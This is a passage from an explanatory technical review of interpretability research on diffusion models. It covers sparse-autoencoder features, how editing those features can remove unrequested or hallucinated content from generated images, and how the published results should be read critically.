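x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and the shift both depend on the step. Their starting values come from the part of PixArt that makes similar adjustments inside the model itself. Another term in the loss penalises changes between neighbouring steps. On new images, the adjustment lowered the reconstruction error by 17% to 19% compared with an otherwise similar autoencoder, and training converged faster.

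TIDE's autoencoders reconstruct activations very accurately, but they have up to 73,728 features and a sparsity setting of 5%. If that setting is the share of features active at once, up to about 3,700 features can contribute to each reconstruction, compared with 160 for Surkov and colleagues. Using more features makes an activation easier to reconstruct, so the accuracy figures aren't comparable.

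Yeung and colleagues wanted to know when a feature enters the picture. As an earlier section explained, a linear formula can predict most of an activation from the one recorded before it. An autoencoder trained on whole runs would therefore spend many of its features on content that is merely carried forward. The team's residualized autoencoder keeps the first activation, a₀, and replaces each later one with the part that the formula fails to predict:

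rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

It then encodes a₀ and the five residuals together as a single list of 7,680 numbers. Each feature covers the whole run but tends to be concentrated where something new appears. In 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the change fell between two neighbouring recorded steps, compared with 4% of the features for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations.

To test whether this timing is real, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then estimated the time of the change from the five features that had changed most. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for the raw version, which is no better than chance. However, the reconstruction of the activations is less accurate, explaining 47% of the variance instead of 58%.

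Yeung and colleagues also compared their method with a TIDE-style autoencoder on a small transformer that generates images by category. Using five features, their method identified when a change occurred in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the TIDE-style autoencoder and 33% by chance. A tool like this could show when an unrequested rider enters a picture, and therefore when to start an edit. But they acknowledge that the timing doesn't reveal what a feature means or whether it causes the change.

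### What the blocks of SDXL-Turbo do

Changing a feature may have little effect if its block has little influence on the picture. SDXL-Turbo's U-Net has eleven blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues disabled them one at a time and chose the four that affected the picture most. Each block's name gives its position in the U-Net, with "down" for the first half, "mid" for the bottleneck and "up" for the second half.

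- *down.2.1* affects composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects.
- *mid.0* has subtle effects that are hard to describe. Some of its features respond to a position in the picture, such as the lower right of a face.
- *up.0.0* adds local details, such as collars and buttons.
- *up.0.1* adds colour, texture and style.

The first and last of these roles were already familiar to users of the model. To test them more carefully, Surkov and colleagues turned features up and down and measured how much the pixels changed where the feature was active and where it was not. These are the average changes for the strongest reduction, on a scale from 0 to 765:

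| Block | Change where active | Change where inactive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 | 4.7 |

(The paper's table labels the two areas the other way round, but its text makes sense only with the labels used here.) Reducing a feature in down.2.1 changes nearly the whole picture, while the effect of the same edit in up.0.1 mostly stays in place. To isolate what a feature adds, the team also activated features with an empty prompt. For features in up.0.1, a scoring model gave the resulting pictures slightly higher texture scores than it gave real photographs of textures.

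The most relevant example of removing unrequested content is a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Turning down one feature in down.2.1 removed people from the background, and turning down others removed umbrellas and strings of lights. None of these were in the prompt, although a party may imply some of them. A single picture shows that such an edit is possible, but not how often it works.

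In a larger comparison, however, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from nearly identical prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny, and ranked the features that differed between them. Most of the top features for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for changes to objects came from up.0.0. To the team's surprise, few came from down.2.1, possibly because the pictures in each pair had almost the same composition, so the composition features hardly differed. A hallucinated rider changes the composition, so down.2.1 would still be a sensible place to look for its feature.

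### From a concept to an edit

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Generate pictures with and without the concept, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Encode the activations and rank the features by how strongly they are associated with the concept.
3. In a new run, mark the image positions where the top features are active.
4. Choose the strength of the edit.
5. Change the activations at the marked positions.
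6. Let the rest of the network run on the changed activations, and repeat the edit at later denoising steps.

For the ranking, Cywiński and Deja calculate a score for each feature i at each denoising step t:

score(i, t) = μ(i, t, D_c) / (Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_c) + δ) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / (Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_¬c) + δ)

D_c is the set of activations with the concept, D_¬c is the set without it, and μ is a feature's average activation over a set. The tiny number δ prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation, so the score is how much that share rises when the concept is present. Before choosing the top features, Cywiński and Deja discard dead features and those that are active unusually often.

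The choice of comparison pictures can change which feature scores highest. Suppose that in pictures of riders on horses, the horse feature has 12% of the activity and the rider feature has 6%. If the comparison pictures show horses alone, the horse feature still has about 12% and scores close to zero, while the rider feature scores almost 0.06. If they show random scenes with few horses, the horse feature may score highest, at 0.11, and the edit would then remove the horse.

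Cywiński and Deja sort the activations by prompt, which makes sense for removing things that people request. If the goal is to remove riders that nobody requested, the prompt in both sets would be "a horse", so a person or a detector would have to sort the images by whether they contain a rider.

A single concept may also correspond to several features. The top features for dogs in SAeUron included separate ones for ears and paws. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, try to avoid this problem, known as feature splitting, by assigning each concept to one feature in advance. They first train an ordinary autoencoder and find the highest-scoring feature for each concept. Further training then adds a penalty of

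−log σ(v)

whenever the concept is present, where v is the value of the assigned feature before TopK and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the feature is strongly active. A second penalty discourages features for different kinds of concept, such as objects and styles, from being active together. Afterwards, an edit needs only one feature per concept, which cuts the search for good settings by about 97%.

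However, SAEmnesia takes its labels from the prompts, so an unrequested rider in a picture would have no label. The concepts also have to be known before training, which is a problem when the additions are unexpected.

D-Scope, by Xu and colleagues, finds features from a written query instead. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model trained to match images with text, converts the patches to vectors. D-Scope averages these vectors, giving more weight to the patches that activate the feature most strongly, and selects the feature whose average is closest to the query.

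A query such as "red dress" tends to select a feature for dresses rather than for redness. D-Scope can therefore subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching, which improved the edits with every autoencoder tested. To isolate the rider in "a horse with a rider", it would subtract the vector for "a horse". But D-Scope selects a feature by what activates it, and Xu and colleagues point out that this is different from how the feature's direction changes the picture.

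### Marking the positions and choosing the strength

Once the features are known, the software needs to know where to apply the edit. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, write the rule as a mask over image positions p:

M(p) = 1 if zᵢ(p) > μ(i, t, D) for at least one selected feature i, and 0 otherwise

D is the full set of recorded activations, with and without the concept. A position counts if one of the features is more active there than on average. SAeUron applies the same threshold to each feature separately. Xu and colleagues instead generate the unedited picture first and use segmentation software to outline the object. In Surkov and colleagues' app, the user can draw the area by hand.

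A mask based on features can miss the target, because a feature isn't always active when its subject is present. For each feature in down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from 100 captions that closely matched the feature's description. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60% of its pictures, and it covered more than a tenth of the image in 40%. Some descriptions were imprecise, and the model sometimes failed to draw what the caption described, so the features may be more reliable than these figures suggest.

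Researchers also measure strength in different units. Surkov and colleagues add or subtract a fixed amount of a direction, or an amount proportional to the feature's activation. Xu and colleagues measure strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that step, which makes settings easier to compare across models. Cywiński and Deja use a negative multiplier. A multiplier of −1 on a single feature worked for every artistic style, but they had to tune the multiplier and the number of features separately for each object.

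### Two ways to turn a feature down

The first way is to subtract the feature's direction from the activation at the marked positions:

x′ = x − a · dᵢ

where a is the strength. (Cassano and colleagues' version in *Look But Don't Touch* has a minus sign and also a negative strength, which taken literally would add the feature.)

The second is to rescale the feature's activation before decoding:

zᵢ′ = m · zᵢ

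x′ = W_dec z′ + b + (x − x̂)

The bracketed term restores the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild. In SAeUron, m = γ · μ(i, t, D_c), where γ is the negative multiplier and μ is the feature's average activation when the concept is present. The same γ therefore produces a stronger edit for features that are usually more active.

The two methods are more alike than they look. Everything that the edit leaves alone cancels out, and the second form becomes

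x′ = x − (1 − m) · zᵢ · dᵢ

So rescaling also subtracts the feature's direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature is. Setting m to zero is ablation. SAeUron also describes its edit as ablation, but it uses a negative m, which goes beyond removing the feature and pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

The equivalence holds only if the reconstruction error is added back. Cywiński and Deja add it back, but *Look But Don't Touch* describes rescaling without this step, replacing the activation with the decoder's output. This changes the activation even when no feature is changed. To avoid this, Surkov and colleagues subtract directions from the original activation.

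The two-neuron network shows what the strength does. The starting activation is (2.9, 1.2), and the rider feature has an activation of 1.5. Ablation subtracts 1.5 d₂:

(2.9, 1.2) − (0.9, 1.2) = (2, 0)

The rider has gone and exactly 2 units of horse remain. Now suppose the multiplier m is −2, which turns the rider's activation from 1.5 into −3. This subtracts 4.5 d₂:

(2.9, 1.2) − (2.7, 3.6) = (0.2, −2.4)

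The edit targeted only the rider, but it also reduced the component along the horse direction from 2.9 to 0.2. In one sense the horse is still there, because (0.2, −2.4) equals 2 d₁ − 3 d₂, and a later layer with the weights (1, −0.75) would still detect 2 units of it. But a layer that measured only the component along d₁ would detect almost none. The rider's coefficient of −3 is also unusual, since feature activations are normally positive or zero.

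In practice, ablation may not be enough to remove the rider. The autoencoder may underestimate the rider feature's activation, other features may represent parts of the rider, and other blocks may add the rider back. Cassano and colleagues' *Look But Don't Touch* shows pictures of horses in which weaker edits left the horse partly visible and strong ones badly damaged the image.

### Continuing the run

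Editing one layer may not be enough in a transformer. To make features take effect in FLUX, Surkov and colleagues added the direction after every layer from the 18th onwards.

Classifier-free guidance introduces another complication, because the network runs both with and without the prompt. Suppose an edit shifts the noise prediction by the same amount, Δ, in each run. With a guidance scale of s, the combined prediction shifts by

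- Δ if the edit is the same in both runs,
- s · Δ if the edit is only in the prompted run,
- (2s − 1) · Δ if the edit is in the prompted run and its opposite is in the unprompted one.

At the common setting of s = 7.5, these are Δ, 7.5 Δ and 14 Δ. Real edits won't shift both predictions equally, but Surkov and colleagues observed the same pattern in SDXL. When they added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, the texture didn't appear, even at double strength. It appeared when they added the feature only to the prompted run, and the results were best when they also subtracted it from the unprompted run. Turning a feature down would mean reversing these signs.

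Cywiński and Deja apply their autoencoder to both runs of classifier-free guidance, with and without the prompt, so some of their edit probably cancels out when the feature is active in both. This doesn't happen in SDXL-Turbo, which doesn't use guidance by default.

The edit doesn't have to be applied at every step. Shabalin and colleagues edited only the first five of seven steps in FLUX.1, because editing all seven caused visible artifacts. SAEmnesia can skip the first few steps instead, which preserves more of the original layout. Surkov and colleagues found that edits to SDXL changed less of the picture when they began later, and that features in up.0.1 began to take effect later than those in down.2.1. An edit to remove a rider would probably have to begin early, before the composition is fixed, while an edit to change the colour of the saddle could begin later.

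## Can a model's internal features reveal a hallucination?

A feature for riders is active when a picture contains a rider, whether or not anyone requested one. On its own, it can't distinguish a correct picture from a hallucination. There are four possible cases:

| | Picture shows a rider | Picture shows no rider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt requests or implies a rider | Correct | Omission |
| Prompt does neither | Unrequested content | Correct |

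A rider feature is active in both cells in the left column, whereas a feature for the hallucination itself would be active only in the lower-left cell.

Detection doesn't require such a feature, though. Let o be 1 if the picture shows a rider and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the prompt requests or implies a rider and 0 otherwise. Then o − r is 1 for unrequested content, −1 for an omission and 0 for a correct picture, so a detector that can read both o and r can find either error by subtraction. For structural hallucinations, by contrast, a single feature could be almost enough. A feature for malformed hands could detect a sixth finger, which is an error unless the prompt asks for it.

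Some researchers look for signs of hallucination in the generator's own activations while the picture is forming, when they can still stop or change the run. Others analyse the finished picture with features from a different network, which can reveal a faulty picture but doesn't identify anything inside the generator to weaken.

### The layout at the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used software to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline closely enough.

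They then tried to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear in the finished picture. At every image position, they took the most active features and compared their labels with the noun. The positions with similar labels formed a predicted outline P, which they scored against the outline T that the software found in the finished picture:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

The score is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the clean image is still a blur, features from the U-Net's bottleneck scored about 0.26. Two outlines of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area. This is a rough prediction, since an outline around the whole picture would score the same for an object that fills 26% of it. Accuracy improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

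All of these are object features, and Tinaz and colleagues scored only nouns that were in the prompt and that the software could find in the finished picture (the upper-left cell of the table). The results therefore don't show whether the features would reveal a missing dog or an unrequested rider. But the same method can search for any word, so an experimenter could look for "rider" in runs prompted with "a horse" and compare the predictions with the finished pictures.

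### Edits work best when the evidence is weakest

Tinaz and colleagues also used the features to edit images. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and weakening them everywhere else. This worked in the first 40% of the run, but the edit had to be strong. They suspect this was because information bypassed the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted half of classifier-free guidance.

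In the middle 40% of the run, the same edit distorted the picture without moving the objects. In one case, it turned a teacup into a book and left the original large book in place. In the last 20%, it changed only small details.

Timing affected style edits differently. Adding a cartoon feature early in generation rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. Adding it midway produced the cartoon look without changing the layout, and adding it near the end changed only fine texture.

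This makes it hard to detect an unrequested rider and then remove it. By the time the rider can be clearly located from the activations, it may be too late to change the composition. An earlier edit can change more of the image but has to be based on a rougher prediction. One alternative to editing is to start again with different noise.

### Restarting when an object is going to be missing

When a prompt names several objects, the choice of seed strongly affects whether they all appear. Betti and colleagues found that only 31% of Stable Diffusion 2's images for four-object prompts contained every object. When they tried 11 seeds per prompt, at least one seed produced all four objects for 80% of these prompts.

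Their system, HEaD+, tries to recognise a bad seed partway through the run. For each requested object, a small network receives three inputs:

- a preview of the finished picture, made by decoding the model's current estimate of the clean image
- the cross-attention map for the object's name
- a text vector for the object's name

The network predicts whether the object will appear. If it predicts that any requested object will be missing, the software stops the run and starts again with another seed. Betti and colleagues trained the network on about 45,000 generated images, using an object detector to label which objects were present. The table shows its accuracy at three points in a 50-step run.

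| Step | Present objects correctly predicted | Missing objects correctly predicted | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.2% | 50.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 64.4% | 30.0% |
| 25 | 93.4% | 77.0% | 14.2% |

The predictions are less reliable for a whole picture than for one object. If errors are independent, a complete picture of four objects has a probability of 0.934⁴, or about 76%, of passing the check at step 25, so HEaD+ would discard roughly a quarter of such pictures.

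The time savings come from a simulation that is probably too optimistic. Its published code treats every failed picture as if all the requested objects were missing, which makes failures easier to catch. It also counts a full run for each good picture that the system stops early, which understates the savings. If exactly one of four objects is missing and only the completed steps of stopped runs are counted, the saving at step 5 falls from about 38% to about 23%.

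In their main test of image quality, Betti and colleagues used prompts that named five objects, checked each run halfway through, and allowed up to five restarts. TokenCompose, in the table below, is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further to match its attention maps to objects.

| Generator | At least four objects | With HEaD+ | All five objects | With HEaD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 11.7% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
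| TokenCompose | 28.8% | 35.3% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| PixArt-α | 42.8% | 51.7% | 8.8% | 12.7% |

The gain of 6 to 8 percentage points for the first two models is in images with four objects. Betti and colleagues call these images complete, but each prompt named five objects, so one could still be missing. The gain in images with all five was between 0.9 and 3.9 points. The network also helped PixArt-α, a transformer, after training only on images from Stable Diffusion 2, which is encouraging. However, the same object detector labelled the training images and scored the results, so the network may have learned some of the detector's mistakes.

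HEaD+ comes closer to detecting a hallucination than an object feature does, because it checks the image, as it forms, against a list of requested objects. It looks for requested objects that are missing (o − r = −1). It does not check for unrequested ones, such as a rider when the prompt is "a horse".

The method also depends less on the generator's internal workings than its design suggests. At step 25, the network recognised 77.0% of missing objects with both the attention maps and the preview, 74.8% without the attention maps, and 62.4% without the preview. This could make it easier to extend the method to unrequested content. A word that isn't in the prompt has no attention map of its own, but the network can still check the preview for the object.

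An optional module checks whether objects are in the right places. On prompts with two objects and one spatial relation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone got the relation right in 49% of the images that contained both objects. Adding HEaD+ without the module lowered this share to 33%, because it selected seeds only for the presence of objects. Adding the module raised the share to 55%.

### Answering questions from activations

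HEaD+ can answer only a fixed kind of question. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trains a language model, called a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer open-ended questions about a picture before it is finished.

The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which represents a 512 × 512 pixel picture with 1,024 image tokens. A small network condenses the activations at those tokens into 64 vectors, which are given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along with a question. Yamamoto and colleagues trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures. Some questions were about details stated in the prompt, and others were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was "capital letter a".

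The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6 of 28. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the answers.

| What the answering model received with the question | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations from a different picture | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| A preview of the finished picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Activations from the right picture (DAO) | 55.3 | 66.6 |

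A separate, older vision-language model with 11 billion parameters answered from the preview, and a stronger one might have extracted more detail from the same blurry image. But the comparison with activations from a different picture doesn't depend on that model, and it shows that DAO used information specific to each run. DAO also did better on the open details than a language model given the prompt itself, so it wasn't just recovering the prompt from the activations and guessing the rest.

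The last column is the most relevant evidence so far for unrequested content, because it concerns things the prompt didn't specify. Yamamoto and colleagues found that answers about the layout and the presence of objects improved relatively little after step 6, which suggests that much of this information was already available by then. Answers about the number of objects improved sharply only later. Low accuracy at an early step may mean that the information is absent or that DAO can't read it.

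However, the experiment doesn't test hallucination detection. The model that wrote questions about each prompt was instructed to skip anything in the prompt that the picture contradicted. If a prompt asked for three apples and the picture showed two, the dataset would not include a question about the number of apples. These cases matter most, because the activations contain information about both the request and the forming picture. The results don't show whether DAO would answer "three" or "two".

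Also, only 3% of the pictures came with a question about an object that wasn't there, so DAO may answer yes too often when asked "Is there a rider?" A useful test would be to ask DAO that question about many pictures of horses, with and without riders, and report both the detections and the false alarms.

Yamamoto and colleagues also used DAO's answers to train small changes to the generator, such as one that could make a picture look more like a pencil sketch. This is evidence that DAO reads information the generator uses. But they studied only one generator and didn't compare the automatic judges with people. They also describe concurrent work by Dahary and colleagues, who found that pictures tended to be better when a language model could answer questions about them from the generator's text-side activations. Poor answers might therefore be a warning sign, but they wouldn't identify a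 particular error.

### Features from a different network

A detector that works on finished pictures can use any network that processes images. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) introduces LanSE, a system that looks for thousands of visual patterns in generated pictures.

To build LanSE, Tang and colleagues trained 200 sparse autoencoders and 50 transcoders on vectors that describe an image and its caption. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the activations of another layer instead of rebuilding its own input. A vision-language model then described what the images that activated each feature had in common. The team discarded features whose descriptions were less than 80% accurate, which left 5,309.

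Physical errors are too rare and varied for this procedure to find reliably. The researchers therefore labelled 300 pictures with such errors and 300 without, trained a simple classifier on them, and used it to find more candidates for people to label. They repeated this several times and trained the transcoders to predict the classifier's internal activations. This produced 383 features for impossible structures and distorted surfaces.

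Four people checked 2,790 pairs of a feature and an image that activated it, and judged that the feature's description fitted the image in 93.2% of cases. For a version trained on chest X-rays, two radiologists judged that the description fitted in 74% of cases. These percentages measure how often a description is right when the feature is active, but not how often the feature stays inactive when the pattern is present. Some descriptions, such as "Human faces and figures in indoor and outdoor settings," are also so broad that they are unlikely to be judged wrong.

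LanSE's results were much weaker in the direct test of error detection. It correctly judged whether a picture contained a physical error for 76.6% of 3,410 labelled pictures. That is barely better than always answering "error", which would have scored 74.0% because 2,522 of the pictures did contain one. GPT-4o scored 72.3%. Five other vision-language models scored between 28% and 35%, not far above the 26% for always answering "no error", so they evidently missed most of the errors.

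LanSE also has a measure that includes the prompt. It lists the features that the image activates and those that the text activates, and counts the differences:

mismatch = Σᵢ |vᵢ − tᵢ|

Here vᵢ is 1 if feature i is active for the image, and tᵢ is 1 if it is active for the text. This is the subtraction from the beginning of this section, except that the absolute value counts both unrequested content and omissions. Counting only the features where vᵢ = 1 and tᵢ = 0 would isolate possible unrequested content.

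Some of those mismatches would be false alarms. For a prompt about a bus making a turn, they included trees, which are common beside roads. For a prompt about a tennis player serving a ball, they included throwing a frisbee, which could mean that the image contains an unrequested frisbee or that the feature confuses the two sports.

### An error feature or a tennis feature?

The follow-up, Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025), in *How does My Model Fail?*, concentrates on physical errors. They trained a classifier to separate faulty pictures from sound ones and then trained what they call a Matryoshka Transcoder on its activations. The name refers to nested Russian dolls, because the first 128 features have to give a usable prediction alone, as do the first 256, and so on up to 2,048:

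L = Σₘ ‖h − (W_dec z₀:ₘ + b)‖²

Here h is the classifier activation to be predicted, and z₀:ₘ contains only the first m features. The nesting encourages early features to represent broad patterns and later features to represent finer ones.

The researchers called a feature relevant if at least 95% of the images that activated it contained an error. 16.0% of the Matryoshka Transcoder's features were relevant, compared with 12.7% for an ordinary transcoder and 6.5% for a sparse autoencoder.

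A high share doesn't prove that a feature represents the error. One of the published examples is active for tennis scenes, and its description mentions distorted anatomy. If generators nearly always draw tennis players badly, a feature that only detects tennis would pass the 95% test. Another example is active for pictures containing text, and its stated error is malformed lettering. Testing each feature on correct pictures of the same subject, such as real photographs of tennis matches, would help show whether it responds to the error or to the subject. A third example responds to hand-drawn styles, which aren't errors if the user wanted a drawing.

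The descriptions provide less independent support than they seem, because the vision-language model was given the share of faulty images when it described a possible error, and was told to be sceptical if that share was below 95%. The share of features with relevant descriptions is also uncertain, because the paper gives 17.5% in the text and 13.0% in a table.

Tang and colleagues then counted how many relevant features were active per picture, on average, for eight generators:

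| Generator | Active error features per picture |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 40.8 |
| Stable Cascade | 43.1 |
| SDXL-large | 46.8 |
| SDXL-medium | 48.7 |
| DALL·E 3 | 49.8 |
| SDXL-base | 53.1 |
| SDXL-turbo | 74.2 |

A single bad hand may activate dozens of overlapping features, so these counts are not hallucination rates. FLUX's 38.0 doesn't mean 38 errors per picture or errors in 38% of pictures. A count for real photographs would make the scale easier to interpret. The ranking agrees with LanSE's, which also placed FLUX first for physical plausibility, but the two systems use similar methods and come from overlapping teams.

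Even so, these features come closest to marking a hallucination, because an impossible body is usually wrong whatever the prompt. The trajectory-variance and intrinsic-dimension filters, by contrast, measure how a picture behaves during denoising and don't identify what is wrong with it. But the features belong to a classifier, so switching them off would change its output but not the picture. They may be most useful for sorting pictures into faulty and sound ones, so that researchers can look for differences in the generator's own activations.

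### Concepts that appear in noise

If a network's features become active on meaningless input, that might be an early sign of hallucination. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on three transformers, none of which generates images: an OpenCLIP vision model, which converts images into vectors, and the language models Pythia-160m and Gemma 2B-IT.

For the vision model, sparse autoencoders were trained only on activations from 1.3 million images of pure noise. Real photographs were then used to find out what the features represented. Many features had a clear theme, meaning that the 16 photographs that activated them most had closely related labels. For some, adding the feature's direction to the activations made the model give the matching label to all 32 unrelated images in a test.

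Scrambled input had a similar effect. Cutting photographs into small squares and shuffling them activated up to 38 more features on average than the intact photographs did. Shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more in Pythia. The increase was largest in the middle layers of both models.

To test the link to hallucination, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma summarise 1,006 articles and another model score the summaries for unsupported statements. Using the features that each article activated, they could predict with 73% accuracy whether its summary would score above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing. They measured the features before Gemma wrote anything, so the features may mark articles that are hard to summarise rather than the invented statements themselves.

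Suresh and colleagues set the ten of 16,384 features most closely associated with hallucination to zero, then had Gemma summarise the articles again. For the quarter of articles with the worst original scores, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this fall could be regression to the mean, since unusually bad summaries tend to improve on almost any second attempt. The edit also replaced Gemma's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may itself have affected the summaries. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features in the same way would show how much of the improvement depended on the choice of features.

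The idea doesn't transfer easily to image generators. A photograph classifier that finds a dog in pure noise has made a mistake, but a diffusion model's task is to turn noise into something meaningful. Tinaz and colleagues' features for requested objects were active at the first step, which was a sign that the model was working. If a rider feature becomes active in noise, that is evidence that the image will contain a rider, but we can only tell whether the rider is a mistake by checking the prompt.

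## What reductions have feature edits achieved?

No published study seems to have measured how often a text-to-image diffusion model hallucinates before and after turning down sparse-autoencoder features. Two searches of a preprint archive and one of the wider web in December 2026 found none, but they could easily have missed a paper, and none specifically targeted structural errors such as extra fingers. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* reports a hallucination rate before and after a correction, but the correction changes the guidance, not the features.

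Researchers have instead measured the removal of a chosen concept, such as dogs, Van Gogh's style or nudity. They edit the features associated with the concept and count how often it still appears. Some of the results are impressive, but whether they would carry over to unrequested content, such as a rider the prompt didn't mention, depends on what the researchers counted.

### Removing objects and styles

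Many of the results come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. It supplies a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on those objects and styles, along with classifiers that name the object or style in a picture. Cywiński and Deja describe its three main scores. If the goal is to remove dogs, they are:

- *Unlearning accuracy (UA)*: among images from prompts that request dogs, the share that the classifier does not label as dogs.
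- *In-domain retain accuracy (IRA)*: among images of the other objects, the share that the classifier still labels correctly.
- *Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA)*: the share of images whose style the classifier still labels correctly.

If the goal is to remove a style, objects and styles swap roles. The table gives all three scores in percent, and higher is better for each.

| Method and source | Removed | UA | IRA | CRA | Mean |
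|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja) | Styles | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja) | Objects | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAeUron, run again (Cassano and colleagues) | Objects | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAEmnesia (Cassano and colleagues) | Objects | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

Styles were easy to remove and needed only one feature each. For objects, Cywiński and Deja used between one feature (cats) and 30 (trees and waterfalls), with multipliers between −5 and −30. Horses and humans took 25 features each, and humans were still among the harder objects to remove, which suggests that unwanted riders may be hard to remove too. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with churches. Suppressing any one of the five most active features never removed them completely.

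Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia beats SAeUron by 9.2 points on average. They compared it with their own run of SAeUron's public code, which scored well below the published results despite using the same multipliers. The gain over the published results is only about 1.5 points. In that comparison, SAEmnesia looks more like a different compromise than a general improvement, since it removes more of the targeted objects but preserves fewer of the others. The two SAeUron results also differ by almost 8 points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

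Unlearning accuracy also has a ceiling below 100%, because the classifier has to choose one of 20 object labels even when the picture contains none of those objects. Cywiński and Deja point out that its answers become largely random once the object is gone. If it chose labels evenly at random, an edit that removed every dog would score about 95%. A ruined picture can also count as a success, because the classifier won't find a dog in it either. *Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano and colleagues) proposes replacing the affected patches instead of steering, to avoid this kind of damage.

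A tool against hallucination would have to suppress many different objects, often ones that nobody had anticipated. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Many styles at once.* Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles together, and the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 97% of images.
- *Many objects at once.* When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy was 92%, but the average of its two retention scores fell to 61%.
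- *Unfamiliar styles.* Cywiński and Deja also trained an autoencoder on only half of the styles. Unlearning accuracy was almost 100% for those styles and 51% for the rest.

### Results from other generators

All of the scores above come from one old model. Cassano and colleagues also tested SDXL-Turbo, where SAEmnesia had an unlearning accuracy of 63.6% but an in-domain retain accuracy of only 45.2%. An autoencoder like Surkov and colleagues', trained without concept labels, scored 13.9% and 85.6% on the same measures. The two accuracies average 54.4% for SAEmnesia and 49.7% for the other autoencoder, while an unedited model would average 50% by removing nothing and keeping everything. Cassano and colleagues call these results preliminary because the benchmark's classifiers were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

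Xu and colleagues found that the benchmark's style classifier was right less than 10% of the time on unedited pictures from SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. An edit that did nothing would therefore have an unlearning accuracy of about 90%.

Xu and colleagues trained a new style classifier for each generator and kept only the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably. They tested each style with eight kinds of object and five seeds. For every unedited picture, they generated edited versions with the same prompt and starting noise. One edit turned down a feature associated with the picture's style, and a control edit turned down a mismatched feature.

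| Generator | Suppression with the style's feature | Suppression with a mismatched feature |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 53.8% | 3.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 44.0% | 1.2% |

Suppression was incomplete and varied widely between styles. The figures also come from configurations that the researchers selected from 15 autoencoders per generator, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works. The control still makes this one of the most convincing experiments on feature edits, because the mismatched features would also have suppressed the style if disturbing any feature were enough to spoil it.

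Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark for edits to individual pictures. According to Xu and colleagues, it selects features by comparing paired runs, as in the earlier example of the pig and the bunny. This comparison is harder to set up for an unrequested rider, because the correct and faulty pictures have the same prompt, "a horse". The researcher would have to find a seed that gives a riderless horse in a similar scene.

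### Erasing celebrities and Snoopy

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, erased 50 celebrities at once by editing features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a method they call Interpret then Deactivate. Recognition software identified none of the 50 in pictures meant to show them. For 100 other celebrities, the software was right 89.1% of the time, the same as without the edit.

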